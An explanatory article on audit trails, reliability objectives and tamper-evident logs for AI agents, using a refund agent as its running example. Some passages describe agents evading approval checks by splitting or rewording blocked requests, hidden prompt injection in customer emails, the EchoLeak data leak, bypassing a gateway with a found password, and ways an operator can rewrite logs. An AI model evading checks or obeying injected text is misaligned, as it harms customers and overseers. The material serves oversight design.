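# Audit trails and service-level objectives for AI agents: what they record, what they prove, and what they cannot show about a model's reasoning

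## What an AI agent does, and what logs and service-level objectives are

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model (a system that takes in text and produces text) chooses actions, such as database queries, payments, emails or changes to code. The ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles the model's input, carries out the actions it chooses and returns the results. After each result, the model chooses again, until the task ends. One execution of the agent on one task is called a run.

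Companies that operate agents use two practices from older kinds of software. They keep an audit trail, an ordered record of what the software did, on whose authority and with what outcome, so that someone else can check it later. They also set service-level objectives, which are targets for how often the software must work over a stated period. Both practices were developed for programs whose behaviour a programmer had written out in advance. In an agent, a model chooses the actions, and nobody wrote down the rule by which it chooses.

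For example, a retailer might use an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds through a payments system. An employee must approve refunds above $200. The agent makes 20,000 runs in 28 days, a little over 700 a day, which is more than the retailer's staff can read closely.

### The steps of one run

A customer who bought an $80 kettle and a $180 mixer in a single order writes that the kettle arrived cracked. The agent handling the message follows a loop that most agents share, and no single party controls all of it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives a first-hand account of this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

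1. The harness assembles the input: the retailer's instructions and refund policy, a list of the tools the model may use, and the email. The retailer controls the instructions and the tools, and the customer controls the email. The company that provides the model has a hand in it too. In Codex, according to Bolin, the user's software supplies the tools and instructions, but OpenAI's server sets the order of the opening parts and adds a system message of its own. A retailer that rents a model on such terms may not hold the exact text that the model received.

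2. The model produces output. The provider controls this step, since it runs the model on its own machines. The output is either a final message or a request for an action. The refund agent's model first asks for the order, and once it has the order it asks for a refund.

3. The request takes the form of a tool call: structured text that names an operation and its details, such as a refund of $80 against a given order number. The retailer decides which operations are on offer, and the model fills in the details. No money has moved yet.

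4. The retailer's software checks the request against the retailer's rules. A refund of $80 passes, and one of $240 would wait for an employee. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, report on Aegis, a program that sits between model and tools and allows each call, blocks it or holds it for a human. Over 1,000 calls in a row it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. Delay is therefore a poor reason to leave the check out.

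5. The payments company executes the refund, under its own rules, and keeps its own record. The retailer's safeguards end at this boundary. Codex has a similar edge: its sandbox, a restricted area for running commands, covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself provides, and Bolin notes that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

6. The payments system sends back a confirmation or an error. The harness, which the retailer controls, adds this result to the model's input, and the provider runs the model again. A refund may take two or three passes through the loop. Bolin mentions that a coding agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it stops.

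7. The model writes a message that contains no further tool call, and the loop ends. The harness sends the message to the customer: the $80 is on its way. The wording comes from the model, the retailer decides what to do with it, and nothing in the loop itself compares it with the payment record.

Testers distinguish between what an agent says it did and the outcome. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines the outcome of a run as the final state of the system that the agent acted on. An agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. For the refund agent, the outcome is whether the $80 is in the customer's account, whatever the closing message says.

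### Debugging log, transcript and audit trail

A single run can have three records that differ in who reads them and for what purpose, though people often call all of them "the logs".

Engineers keep a debugging log for their own use in finding faults. It might record that the payments system took thirty seconds to answer and that the harness tried again. They can keep only a sample of the entries, change the format from week to week, and delete the log once they have fixed the fault.

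A transcript is the harness's record of a run, containing the inputs, the model's output, the tool calls and their results. Developers and testers read it to see how the agent behaved and to grade it. Because it records the exchange between the harness and the model, it can miss what happens elsewhere. For example, when an employee approves a $240 refund in another program, the transcript may contain only the word "approved".

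An audit trail is read by people outside the team that ran the agent, such as an auditor, a card company settling a dispute or a court. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* as "a chronological record of system activities". Its definition of an *audit trail* is stricter, requiring a record sufficient for a reader to reconstruct and examine the sequence of events around an operation, from its start to its result.

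A large volume of records is not enough to make them sufficient. Nian and colleagues give each machine-checkable rule, such as "this tool requires prior approval", three possible results for a given record: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the record does not contain enough information to decide. If the retailer's record has no field for approvals, every refund above $200 gets the third result, however many other events the record contains.

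The trail should also record failed attempts. Suppose the model asks to refund the whole $260 order, the check holds the request for an employee, and the model then asks for $130 twice. A list of completed payments would show only two refunds, each below the limit. Nian and colleagues describe the same problem. In their example, a policy check blocks an agent's email and then approves a reworded version, and an auditor who has no record of the blocked attempt cannot tell whether the agent followed the rule or evaded it. A 2026 opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine similarly argues that an agent whose request is blocked should not start looking for another route without anyone seeing it do so.

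### Indicators, objectives, agreements and error budgets

Service-level objectives come from site reliability engineering, a way of running large online services that was developed at Google. Ben Treynor Sloss recounts in the *Introduction* to Google's book on the subject that he joined the company in 2003 to run a "Production Team" of seven engineers. He hired software engineers for operations and had them build systems to do work that administrators had often done by hand.

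Discussions of agent reliability often use four terms from that practice. A service-level indicator (SLI) measures how well the service is doing. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends expressing it as the number of good events divided by the total number of events. A service-level objective (SLO) is the target that the indicator must meet over a stated period. A service-level agreement (SLA) is an explicit or implicit contract with users that sets consequences for meeting or missing the objective. An error budget is the share of events that the objective allows to fail, which is 100% minus the SLO.

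The refund agent's indicator might be the share of runs that end in the correct refund or a correct refusal. With an objective of 99% over 28 days, the error budget is 200 of the 20,000 runs. To tell whether there is also an agreement, Google's *Service Level Objectives* suggests asking "what happens if the SLOs aren't met?" If the retailer handles refunds for independent sellers and owes them a rebate whenever it misses 99%, it has an SLA. Without a rebate or similar consequence, it has only an SLO.

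Google's teams compare the rate of failures with the error budget when they decide whether to release a new version, so a team that has used up its budget has a reason to stop making changes. The comparison is useful only if the indicator counts the right failures.

### Where conventional practice falls short

Google's *Implementing SLOs* uses a mobile phone game as its worked example. A response from the game's servers counts against the objective if its status code is in the 500s, which means that the server itself failed. Every other response counts as a success. This shortcut is reasonable for a game because a programmer has fixed what each request does, so a request that completes has usually done what it should.

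The customer reports a cracked kettle, and the refund agent refunds $180, the price of the mixer. The amount is under $200, so no employee looks at it. The payments system accepts the request and returns a success code, and the customer receives a polite message. Under the same rule, the error count for this run is zero.

Mistakes of this kind are common in tests. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested models on simulated airline customer service and looked for four kinds of violation, including unauthorised changes and skipped identity checks. Wrong charges and refunds were the most frequent kind across all the models. The test had only 26 tasks and a language model judged the results, so the ranking is more reliable than any exact rate. The newest models broke the rules much less often overall.

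Google advises site reliability engineers to track correctness in all systems, but says that ensuring it is usually not the reliability team's responsibility, because it often depends more on the data than on the infrastructure. Its guidance includes ways to measure correctness, such as feeding in cases with known answers. With an agent, the reliability team has to take responsibility for correctness too, because the service the agent provides is to get the refund right.

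Deciding what counts as right also takes some care. Anthropic's example test for a refund agent checks, among other things, that the agent verified the customer's identity, the ticket is resolved, the refund went through and the amount was at most $100. An agent that refunded $95 for the $80 kettle would pass all four of these checks.

Conventional practice also assumes that the same input leads to the same or nearly the same behaviour. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran every task five times. Where a model allowed it, they set its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses the next word, to zero, but results still varied. The remaining variation arises because computers round numbers as they calculate, and the order of the calculations can change with how busy the server is.

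Their score for consistent outcomes takes the success rate *p* of each task, computes (2*p* − 1)², and averages over tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Four successes in five runs give only 0.36. The researchers found low scores across all models, which means that an agent able to solve a task often fails at it on another try, though not necessarily half the time.

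The more often a customer deals with the agent, the more likely it is to fail them at least once, even if its failure rate is small. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. Besides randomness, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) attributes unreliability to ambiguous instructions and to differences in the strategy an agent adopts. If the refund policy doesn't mention delivery charges, for example, the refund agent may repay them on Monday but not on Tuesday.

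This variation makes a single successful test weaker evidence, so *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) asks for repeated runs, with extra runs where results vary or mistakes are more serious. It also means that an audit trail has to supply evidence from the original run that a rerun may not reproduce. With a conventional program, an engineer who lacks a good record can often enter the old input again and see the same fault. If the retailer gives its agent the kettle email a second time, the agent may correctly refund $80, and the retailer would learn little about where the $180 came from.

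### Did it happen, was it permitted, and why did the model choose it?

An accountant at the retailer who finds the $180 refund will have three questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

The payments company's record is better evidence of whether the refund happened than the agent's closing message. *Right to History* (2026), a proposal for verifiable records of agents' actions, separates knowing what happened from proving it to third parties. The retailer's log may satisfy its own staff, but an independent seller who has to pay for the refund has reason to ask for a record the retailer could not have edited.

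Whether the refund was permitted depends on the rule. The $180 refund was within the approval limit but broke the refund policy, which covers only the damaged item. A reviewer therefore needs the rules in force at the time and any approval given. A contributor to Infosecurity Magazine argues that a separate policy layer should make and record this decision, and that operators should not leave it to the model's own reasoning. That seems right, because otherwise the model would be authorizing its own actions.

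The reason the model chose $180 is different from the reason the software allowed the refund. Some designs are meant to record the model's reason. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), which presents reusable designs for agent software, calls for a trail that records what happened and why the agent decided to act, and lists recording a "reasoning chain" among its tasks. Its sample code stores the time, session, action name, phase and any error, none of which holds a reason. A developer could add a field for the text the model wrote before acting, but that text may not report what actually produced the choice.

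Nian and colleagues also ask three questions of an agent's record, the third being who or what was responsible. An auditor can often answer this without knowing why the model acted, because the trail leads from the email to the agent to the payments system, and each link has an owner. To prevent another wrong refund, the retailer still needs to know why. It should change the order format if the model misread a badly formatted order, but that will not help if the customer's email contained a hidden instruction to refund the more expensive item.

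## What can be logged, and at which point in the system

Nobody observes an entire run. The model's provider, the harness, a gateway in front of the tools and the system the agent acts on can each record part of it, so the accountant who found the $180 refund will have to collect records from more than one company.

### Four places to record a run

The provider can record the exact text that the model received and produced. Nobody else can be certain of the input, since the provider's server may add to it. The provider also knows which version of the model ran. It learns what happened to a tool call only if the harness sends the result back to the model. If an employee rejects a refund and the harness stops there, the provider's record ends with the model's request to issue the refund.

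The harness can log more, because it handles the retailer's instructions, the email, every tool call and result, and the retries and errors that never reach the model. But it cannot log what happens inside the tools. If a coding agent runs a script that deletes forty files and prints "done", the harness can record only the command and the word "done". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that the log of an agent that uses a web browser may consist of screen snapshots, which may not reveal that the user agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session.

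A gateway is a program that tool calls pass through on their way from the harness to the tools. Aegis is a gateway that records the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the policy decision. Because a gateway runs before the tool does, it can record its decision before any money moves. It receives the customer's email only if the harness forwards it, and it misses any call that takes another route. An agent that could run commands and had found the payments password could send a refund request directly, and the gateway's log would contain no sign of it.

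The payments company's record is the best evidence that money left the account. It contains the amount, the card, the time and the credential (the password or key) sent with the request, but normally nothing about the email, the refund policy or the employee who approved the payment.

To join these records, an investigator needs an identifier that appears in all of them. The retailer can create a number for each run and attach it to every model call, tool call and payment request, wherever the other company's system accepts a reference. Without a shared identifier, she has to match entries by time and amount, which becomes guesswork when two customers receive $80 in the same minute.

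### One refund, written out in full

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose a format that divides the record of each action into eight fields. Suppose a customer's $240 espresso machine arrives with a broken pump. A mail-sorting agent passes the case to the refund agent, the retailer's check holds the refund, and an employee approves it. The entry might look like this:

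| Field | Entry for the refund |
|---|---|
| Intent | The model requested a refund of $240 on order 58213 |
| Policy evaluation | Rule "above $200 needs approval", policy version 14; verdict: escalate to a person |
| Human approval | Employee 0417 approved at 10:42; the question on the employee's screen; the employee's signature for this refund |
| Execution | The refund tool sent the payments company a request for $240, order 58213, original card |
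| Effects | The payments company returned a confirmation number; the refundable balance fell from $240 to $0 |
| Context provenance | Hashes of the email, the order and the refund policy; live system, not a test |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent program, the refund tool and any added packages |
| Delegation provenance | The mail-sorting agent made the request; hash of its own log entry; authority limited to order 58213 |

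A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, which changes if the data change. The retailer can later use the email's hash to check that the email in its archive is the one the agent read.

Intent and execution have separate fields because they can differ. For example, a model may specify $240 and a faulty tool may send a request for 240 cents. The effects field records what the payments company returned, even if the agent told the customer something different. The approval field includes the question the employee saw, because someone who clicked "Continue?" may not have known that $240 was at stake. A harness can write "approved" even when nobody approved the action. Bindschaedler and colleagues also recommend a cryptographic signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action.

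When a retailer rents its model, the provider can replace the model without changing any program on the retailer's machines. The hashes in the code field would all stay the same, so the retailer should also record the model version that the provider reports.

### Two other formats

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format with twelve mandatory fields. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF has not adopted it. The August 2026 version expires in February 2027.

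One of the twelve fields records whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action. An entry written after a payment may mention a check, but it is poor evidence that the check could have stopped the payment. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the draft requires an entry before any action that moves money, and another should follow with the outcome. A refund agent probably falls outside that class, but the retailer could follow the same practice with little extra work.

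Sharif also distinguishes between agents that write their own logs and agents whose actions a separate program records. An agent that keeps its own log could leave an entry out, so the draft recommends a separate recorder, such as a gateway, for agents with a stronger form of identification. If the retailer runs that gateway, the recorder is independent of the agent but not of the retailer, as an independent seller may point out in a dispute.

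The draft prohibits raw inputs and outputs in the trail to protect personal data. The trail stores hashes of a tool's parameters instead, so the entry for the espresso machine would have a 64-character hash in place of "$240". An auditor could check a copy of the request against the hash, but only if the retailer had kept a copy elsewhere. The draft has fields for referring a decision to a person and for a person overriding the agent, but no dedicated field for an employee agreeing with the agent, so the retailer would have to add one.

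The open-source project OpenTelemetry maintains common formats for the data that engineers use to monitor software. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking it, running a workflow and executing a tool. Another type of span covers each call to a model. According to OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, nearly every span records the type of operation and the provider, but the text of prompts and responses is left out by default because it may contain personal data. With the default settings, the retailer might know how long the model spent on the espresso machine but have no copy of what it read.

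These conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in each of the five releases from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the provider. TrueFoundry, another vendor, notes that the conventions now have their own repository, which still marked them as "Development" and had no official release as of August 21, 2026. A retailer can use the conventions to find faults, but should record the version with the data if it expects anyone to read it years later. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that tools of this kind assume a cooperative operator, which both writes and reads the telemetry.

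### When a record is sufficient

All three formats can produce a great deal of data without showing whether the retailer followed its own rules. Nian and colleagues start from the ruling an auditor has to give and work backwards to what the record must contain. They divide the ruling into five parts, each of which gives them one dimension of auditability: the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence.

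*Action recoverability*, the dimension for the action, has two measures, because a log can include every action but leave out most of the details needed to reconstruct it. Suppose a run has four actions that matter to policy, and an auditor needs five fields to reconstruct each. If all four appear in the log, each with only two of the five fields, the action coverage rate is 4/4 = 1 and the record fidelity is 2/5 = 0.4.

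*Lifecycle coverage* is the share of a run's phases, such as retries, approvals and handovers, that an auditor can identify from the record. A rate of 90% may mean one missing step or a thousand, so the researchers also count the missing content. *Policy checkability* is the share of policies that an auditor can decide from the record. *Responsibility attribution* depends on tracing an action back to whoever started it. *Evidence integrity* has four levels, from a log that anyone can edit without detection to one with digital signatures. The other four dimensions are worth little without it.

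An auditor can decide whether a policy was followed only if they can recover every field the policy requires from the log entries bearing on it. If even one required field is missing from all of those entries, the result is "undecidable".

For the rule on large refunds, *F* contains the amount and the approval. The full record of the espresso machine refund, *R*, includes both, so the auditor can conclude that the retailer complied. If the retailer's engineers remove the approval field from the format, the auditor still has the amount, the payment and the confirmation number, but *R* no longer contains all of *F*, and the result is "undecidable". Nobody can restore the field afterwards. The accountant can ask employee 0417 what happened, but she would be relying on the employee's memory.

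A blank approval field next to a $240 refund indicates a violation only if the software fills in that field every time someone approves. Otherwise, the blank could mean that nobody approved the refund or that the software failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity in their measure of lifecycle coverage, and suggest that resolving it may require explicit markers for the start and end of each phase.

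Their definition is stricter than common sense in one respect. An $80 refund needs no approval, so the amount alone shows that it complied, but the definition still makes the result "undecidable" because the policy lists approval among its required fields. The retailer can avoid this by writing the rule to apply only to refunds above $200 and making sure the record states the amount. A trail that follows Sharif's draft holds only a hash of the amount, so by the same proof an auditor could not decide the rule from that trail alone.

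The proposition covers only rules that a machine can check, which the researchers call structural policies. The $180 refund broke the rule that the retailer pays only for the damaged item, and checking that rule requires someone to read the email and work out which item was damaged. The retailer could have the model fill in a "damaged item" field, and a program could then compare the refund with the price of that item. But if the model had entered "mixer", the $180 refund would pass.

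### How good the evidence is

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three sets of results, all from tools that members of the group built themselves.

Researchers used a scanner to search six open-source agent projects for security weaknesses, reasoning that a system with unchecked inputs is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. The scanner reported 617 findings, 64% of them in tools that accept unvalidated input from the model. These findings measure security directly and auditability only indirectly. The count is also uncertain, because only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. A later version of the scanner reported 680 findings in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and automated sorting classed 615 of them as likely false alarms.

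The Aegis gateway blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set before they took effect, and it wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). It delayed calls by a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and by no more than 23.1 milliseconds in 99% of cases. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample of real ones, blocking them all would be compatible with a gateway that misses about 6% of attacks. The refund agent makes at least two tool calls in a typical run, or 40,000 in 28 days. At the same false-alarm rate, the gateway would wrongly stop 480 of them, about 17 a day.

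The remaining results concern text that several agents wrote together and whose logs are missing. The method slightly alters each agent's word choice according to a secret key, so that someone with the matching registry can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. With four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test without any agent identifiers, it scored between 21.5% and 24.5%, while other methods scored at most 4.2%. Picking an agent at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time. Since the other methods scored below that, the measure presumably requires more than naming the right agent, but the result is still far too weak to hold anyone responsible. The method works only if the operator set it up before the agents wrote anything, and it doesn't recover approvals or payments.

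Nian and colleagues have not fully audited a deployed system or examined any commercial products. Their results make it plausible that an operator can produce the necessary records with little overhead, but do not establish that an auditor with those records would reach the right verdict.

### Delegated work and shared accounts

In the espresso machine case, the customer asked for the refund, the model chose it, the harness held the credential and the payments company carried it out. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, explains that this separation is a risk because it can produce a confused deputy. Security engineers use this term for a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has no right to it.

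They advise tracking both how authority passes from one party to the next and where each piece of information came from. Suppose the customer's email contains white text on a white background, telling the agent to refund the most expensive item in the order. A record of authority would show nothing unusual, because the refund agent is allowed to issue refunds, but a record of where information came from would show that the instruction came from a customer, who is not entitled to set the retailer's policy. The context field in the Flight Recorder format can point an investigator to the email, though a list of what the model read does not establish which part affected the choice.

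Every handover between agents adds a step that the record must include. Suppose the mail-sorting agent summarises an email about a $24 part and writes "$240". The refund agent correctly follows the summary and refunds $240. Aegis would record the refund agent and its session, but not the full chain of requests behind them, so the retailer might spend a week correcting the wrong agent. Nian and colleagues count an action as fully attributed only when the record traces it back to the party that began it.

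The proposed formats handle this in similar ways. In the Flight Recorder, the refund agent's entry contains the hash of the entry recording the mail-sorting agent's request. If the two agents belonged to different companies, the entry should also include a signed statement of how much authority one had given the other. Sharif's format records each delegation in a separate entry, along with any limits on the task, and gives each parallel branch of work its own session number.

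If the retailer's staff, its refund agent and its mail-sorting agent all use one key to the payments system, the payments company sees a single customer. It cannot confirm from its otherwise reliable record which of them acted, whatever format the record uses. Giving each agent its own key solves most of this problem. Shared memory is harder to deal with. Nian and colleagues cite work on agents that serve several users from a common store of notes, where material meant for one user affected another even though nobody had attacked the system. The refund agent might save a note that one seller refunds delivery charges, then apply it to a different seller's customers. To find the cause, an investigator would need to know who wrote the note and in which run.

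### What developers should keep for an investigation

The formats described so far are mainly for establishing what an agent did. Ezell and colleagues focus on finding the cause of an incident, as aviation investigators do, and ask developers and the companies that deploy agents to keep considerably more.

They recommend keeping the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, such as filters and the code that interprets the model's output. If a filter removed a line from the customer's email before the model saw it, only the filter's own log would show the change. The records should include timestamps, anonymised identifiers for users and sessions, and the version of each component. For each new version of the model, developers should also log changes to its training data and methods and to the surrounding code, so that an investigator can check whether a fault appeared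 after an update.

For each tool, the list includes what the agent attempted, what the tool returned, any errors, and the agent's instructions for using it. It also includes whether the agent gained access with the user's credentials, the developer's, or an account it had created for itself. Developers should record the state of the tool before, during and after the agent used it. If the order for the espresso machine already showed a partial refund of $100, the agent's request for $240 would be a mistake, but a record of the request alone would not show that.

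Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports contain redacted logs, and that investigators obtain the complete versions on request. Developers would keep complete logs for a default period, and for longer if an investigation needs them or if the agent does riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account. They acknowledge that some providers offer approved customers agreements under which no data is stored by default, which may make a full investigation impossible. The paper applies its list to only one case, using public information, so nobody yet knows how often the additional records would identify a cause.

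### Whether to keep the model's reasoning text

Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act, and this text is often called the model's reasoning. People disagree about whether the record should include it.

Ezell and colleagues want developers to retain the model's reasoning text. Their example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the fault, but the public accounts do not establish whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for the user's own or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The reasoning text could help show which happened, and the two explanations might call for different repairs. Some guidance on managing agent risks also recommends that developers log how the model divided up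 its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information affected its decisions.

Bindschaedler and colleagues record only the action that the model proposed and deliberately leave out its reasoning text. They argue that this text varies between providers and model versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it.

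The contract is the most serious of these obstacles because the retailer cannot remove it by engineering. The privacy argument is weaker, since the customer's email is private too, and the Flight Recorder encrypts sensitive content and lets the operator disclose one event at a time. The same method could protect reasoning text. The variation between models makes it hard to define a standard field for auditors to compare across systems, but it does not prevent a retailer from storing the text as it arrived.

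Sharif takes a middle position, with an optional field for a hash of the reasoning. An investigator can use the hash to check whether anyone has altered the reasoning text, but only if someone kept the text.

An auditor does not need reasoning text to establish that the retailer paid $240 and that an employee approved it. Someone trying to prevent the next $180 mistake may well want to read that text, though, as Ezell and colleagues also caution, it does not always reflect how the model reached its decision. It therefore seems sensible to keep the text, where the contract permits, in a separate store with the same run number and tighter access, and to leave it out of the audit trail that goes to sellers and card companies.

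## How a log is made tamper-evident, and what that proves

A seller who must pay for a refund, or a card company settling a dispute, will want to know whether anyone changed the retailer's audit trail after the event. The retailer can offer them a tamper-evident log, which lets a reader detect later changes but doesn't prevent them. Engineers build such a log in layers. The simplest layers reveal an edit by a clerk to a single entry, and the most elaborate can reveal changes made by the company that runs the log.

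### Append-only storage and hash chains

The simplest protection is append-only storage, which allows new entries but not changes to old ones. Nian and colleagues rank it only one step above no protection, because nothing links the entries cryptographically. If software enforces the rule, an administrator can turn it off, edit the file and turn it back on. Physical media are harder to bypass. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, the cryptographers Schneier and Kelsey mention write-once disks and paper printouts, and add that cryptography can't prevent someone from deleting entries and can only make the deletion detectable.

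A hash chain puts evidence of tampering in the log itself by storing in each entry the hash of the entry before it. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026), which sets requirements for agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses, defines each hash as *h*ᵢ = H(*r*ᵢ ‖ *h*ᵢ₋₁). Here *r*ᵢ is the content of entry *i*, *h*ᵢ is the entry's hash, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data.

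Suppose the retailer's log has three entries, and the second records a refund that was issued without the required approval. The hashes in this example are invented and shorter than real ones, which usually have 64 characters.

| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80, order 58231, no approval needed | 0000 | a41f |
| 2 | $310, order 58240, approved by: nobody | a41f | 7c02 |
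| 3 | $35, order 58244, no approval needed | 7c02 | e9d5 |

An employee later changes "nobody" to "employee 0417". The payments company's record would not reveal this because it contains no approvals. But the altered entry now has a different hash, say 5d90, while entry 3 still stores 7c02. Anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. The same check reveals a deleted entry or two entries in the wrong order. No entry follows entry 3, so a reader can detect a change to it only by comparing its hash with a copy of e9d5 from somewhere else.

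A chain protects only the data that go into the hash. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, proposes a chained format for agent sessions whose hash covers seven fields, including the tool's name and the time. The hash leaves out the tool's inputs and outputs, so software can shorten long outputs without breaking the chain. When an agent issues a refund, the order number is an input, so someone could change it in the log and the draft's verification program would still report success. An auditor should find out what the hash covers before relying on that result.

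### Why the operator can still rewrite the log

After altering entry 2, the employee can also write 5d90 into entry 3 and compute a new hash for that entry. The chain is then consistent again, and only someone who had noted e9d5 beforehand could detect the change. Rewriting a long log this way is quick. The refund agent makes about 40,000 tool calls in 28 days. At about 48 microseconds per entry, the speed that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured for their own chained log, a program could rebuild the whole chain in about two seconds.

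Digital signatures make it harder for outsiders to rewrite the chain undetected. A signer has a secret private key and a public key that anyone can use to check its signatures. If the retailer signs the latest hash, an intruder without the private key cannot sign a rewritten chain, but the retailer still can. A seller who had kept the earlier signed hash could then prove that the retailer had signed two different histories. Without it, the seller would see only a valid signature.

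She also needs to know whose key it is. Stone's format puts the public key in the same archive as the log, and the draft describes the key as "self-asserted". A forger could create a new key, sign a false log with it and label the key as the retailer's.

Signatures also lose their value if an intruder steals the private key from the logging machine, because he can then sign false versions of old entries. Schneier and Kelsey deal with this by changing the key after every entry. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a starting key, A₀. For each entry *n*, the logging machine takes three steps:

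1. It encrypts the entry and hashes it together with the previous link in the chain, which gives the next link.
2. It uses the current key, Aₙ, to compute an authentication code for that link. Nobody without Aₙ can produce the code.
3. It computes the next key, Aₙ₊₁ = H(Aₙ), and erases Aₙ.

Because nobody can run a hash function backwards, an intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds A₅₀₁ but cannot recover A₅₀₀. He can delete the earlier entries but cannot write convincing replacements. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined this property in 1997 and called it forward integrity. The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can compute every key and check every code.

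The scheme protects the retailer against a break-in, but it protects a seller against the retailer only if someone else runs the trusted machine. Anyone with A₀ can compute all the later keys, so a retailer that controlled both machines could forge the entire log. The trusted machine detects a deletion only when the logging machine next contacts it.

### Checking one entry without reading the whole log

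A seller disputing one refund should not need the retailer's entire log, which contains records of other sellers' business. With a plain hash chain, she needs every link between her entry and the latest hash. A Merkle tree reduces this to a handful of hashes.

Suppose a log has four entries with the hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The software hashes *a* and *b* together to get *g*, hashes *c* and *d* together to get *h*, and then hashes *g* and *h* together to get the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the retailer sends the seller the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of *d* and *g*. She computes *c* from the entry, *h* from *c* and *d*, and the root from *g* and *h*. If her result matches a root that she already trusts, the entry is in the log.

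Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one hash. A log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a prototype that returned a 3-kilobyte proof for a log of 80 million events. A classic hash chain might have required 800 megabytes.

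An inclusion proof ties an entry to one particular root. The root changes as the log grows, and the retailer might leave out an old entry when it computes the new root. A consistency proof shows that a new root covers everything the old root covered. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* gives an example in which a log grows from four entries to seven. The auditor already has the old root, *k*, and the log sends one more hash, *l*, which covers the three new entries. If hashing *k* and *l* together gives the new root, the first four entries have not changed. Other sizes need more hashes, but a log of a million entries never needs more than 21.

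Certificate Transparency is the largest-scale precedent for such logs. It publishes the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites, so a site's owner can notice a certificate they never requested. An independent seller could check a log of refunds in the same way. Someone has to check because, as Crosby and Wallach point out, an operator who knows that nobody will audit an entry can tamper with it undetected, however well the log is designed.

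### Logs that show different histories to different readers

Suppose the retailer shows the card company a version of its log that records an approval for the $310 refund, and shows its own auditor a version that does not. Each version has a valid chain, tree and signature, and consistency proofs will succeed within each. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator could do this in Certificate Transparency, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

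Readers can detect a log that shows them different histories by comparing the roots they received. Crosby and Wallach suggest that clients pass signed roots to several auditors, or that the operator publish its roots where everyone sees the same ones. More recent systems use witnesses, outside parties that store the last root they saw from a log and sign a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. If a log has five witnesses and readers require three signatures, any two sets of three signers share at least one witness, which will not sign both histories if it is honest.

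Another difference, according to Filippo Valsorda, who develops open-source cryptography software, is that readers of the newer logs check the inclusion proof itself, whereas in Certificate Transparency they could rely on the log's signed promise to include an entry.

Witnesses do not examine the entries, so five of them could correctly sign the root of a log full of false approvals. *Transparency Logs*, Transparency.dev's guide for developers, separates checks on the log's operator from the check that its entries are safe to rely on, and warns that people easily forget one or more of these checks.

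### Where to anchor the log

Anchoring means placing the log's current hash, such as its latest root, with an outside party or on a public ledger, so that the operator cannot rewrite earlier entries undetected. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that the hash has to be held outside because an append-only log in the operator's own domain may show tampering, but its readers still have to trust the operator. The anchoring options differ mainly in whom readers have to trust instead.

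| Anchor | What the retailer does | Whom the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Copies each root to storage that refuses changes | Whoever controls the storage, perhaps the retailer itself |
| Timestamping authority | Has an outside organisation sign the root and the time | The authority, for its clock and its key |
| Transparency log | Adds the root to a Merkle log that someone else runs | The log's operator, or enough of its witnesses |
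| Public blockchain | Publishes the root on a ledger that many computers maintain | No single company, but the ledger must stay available and keep its history |

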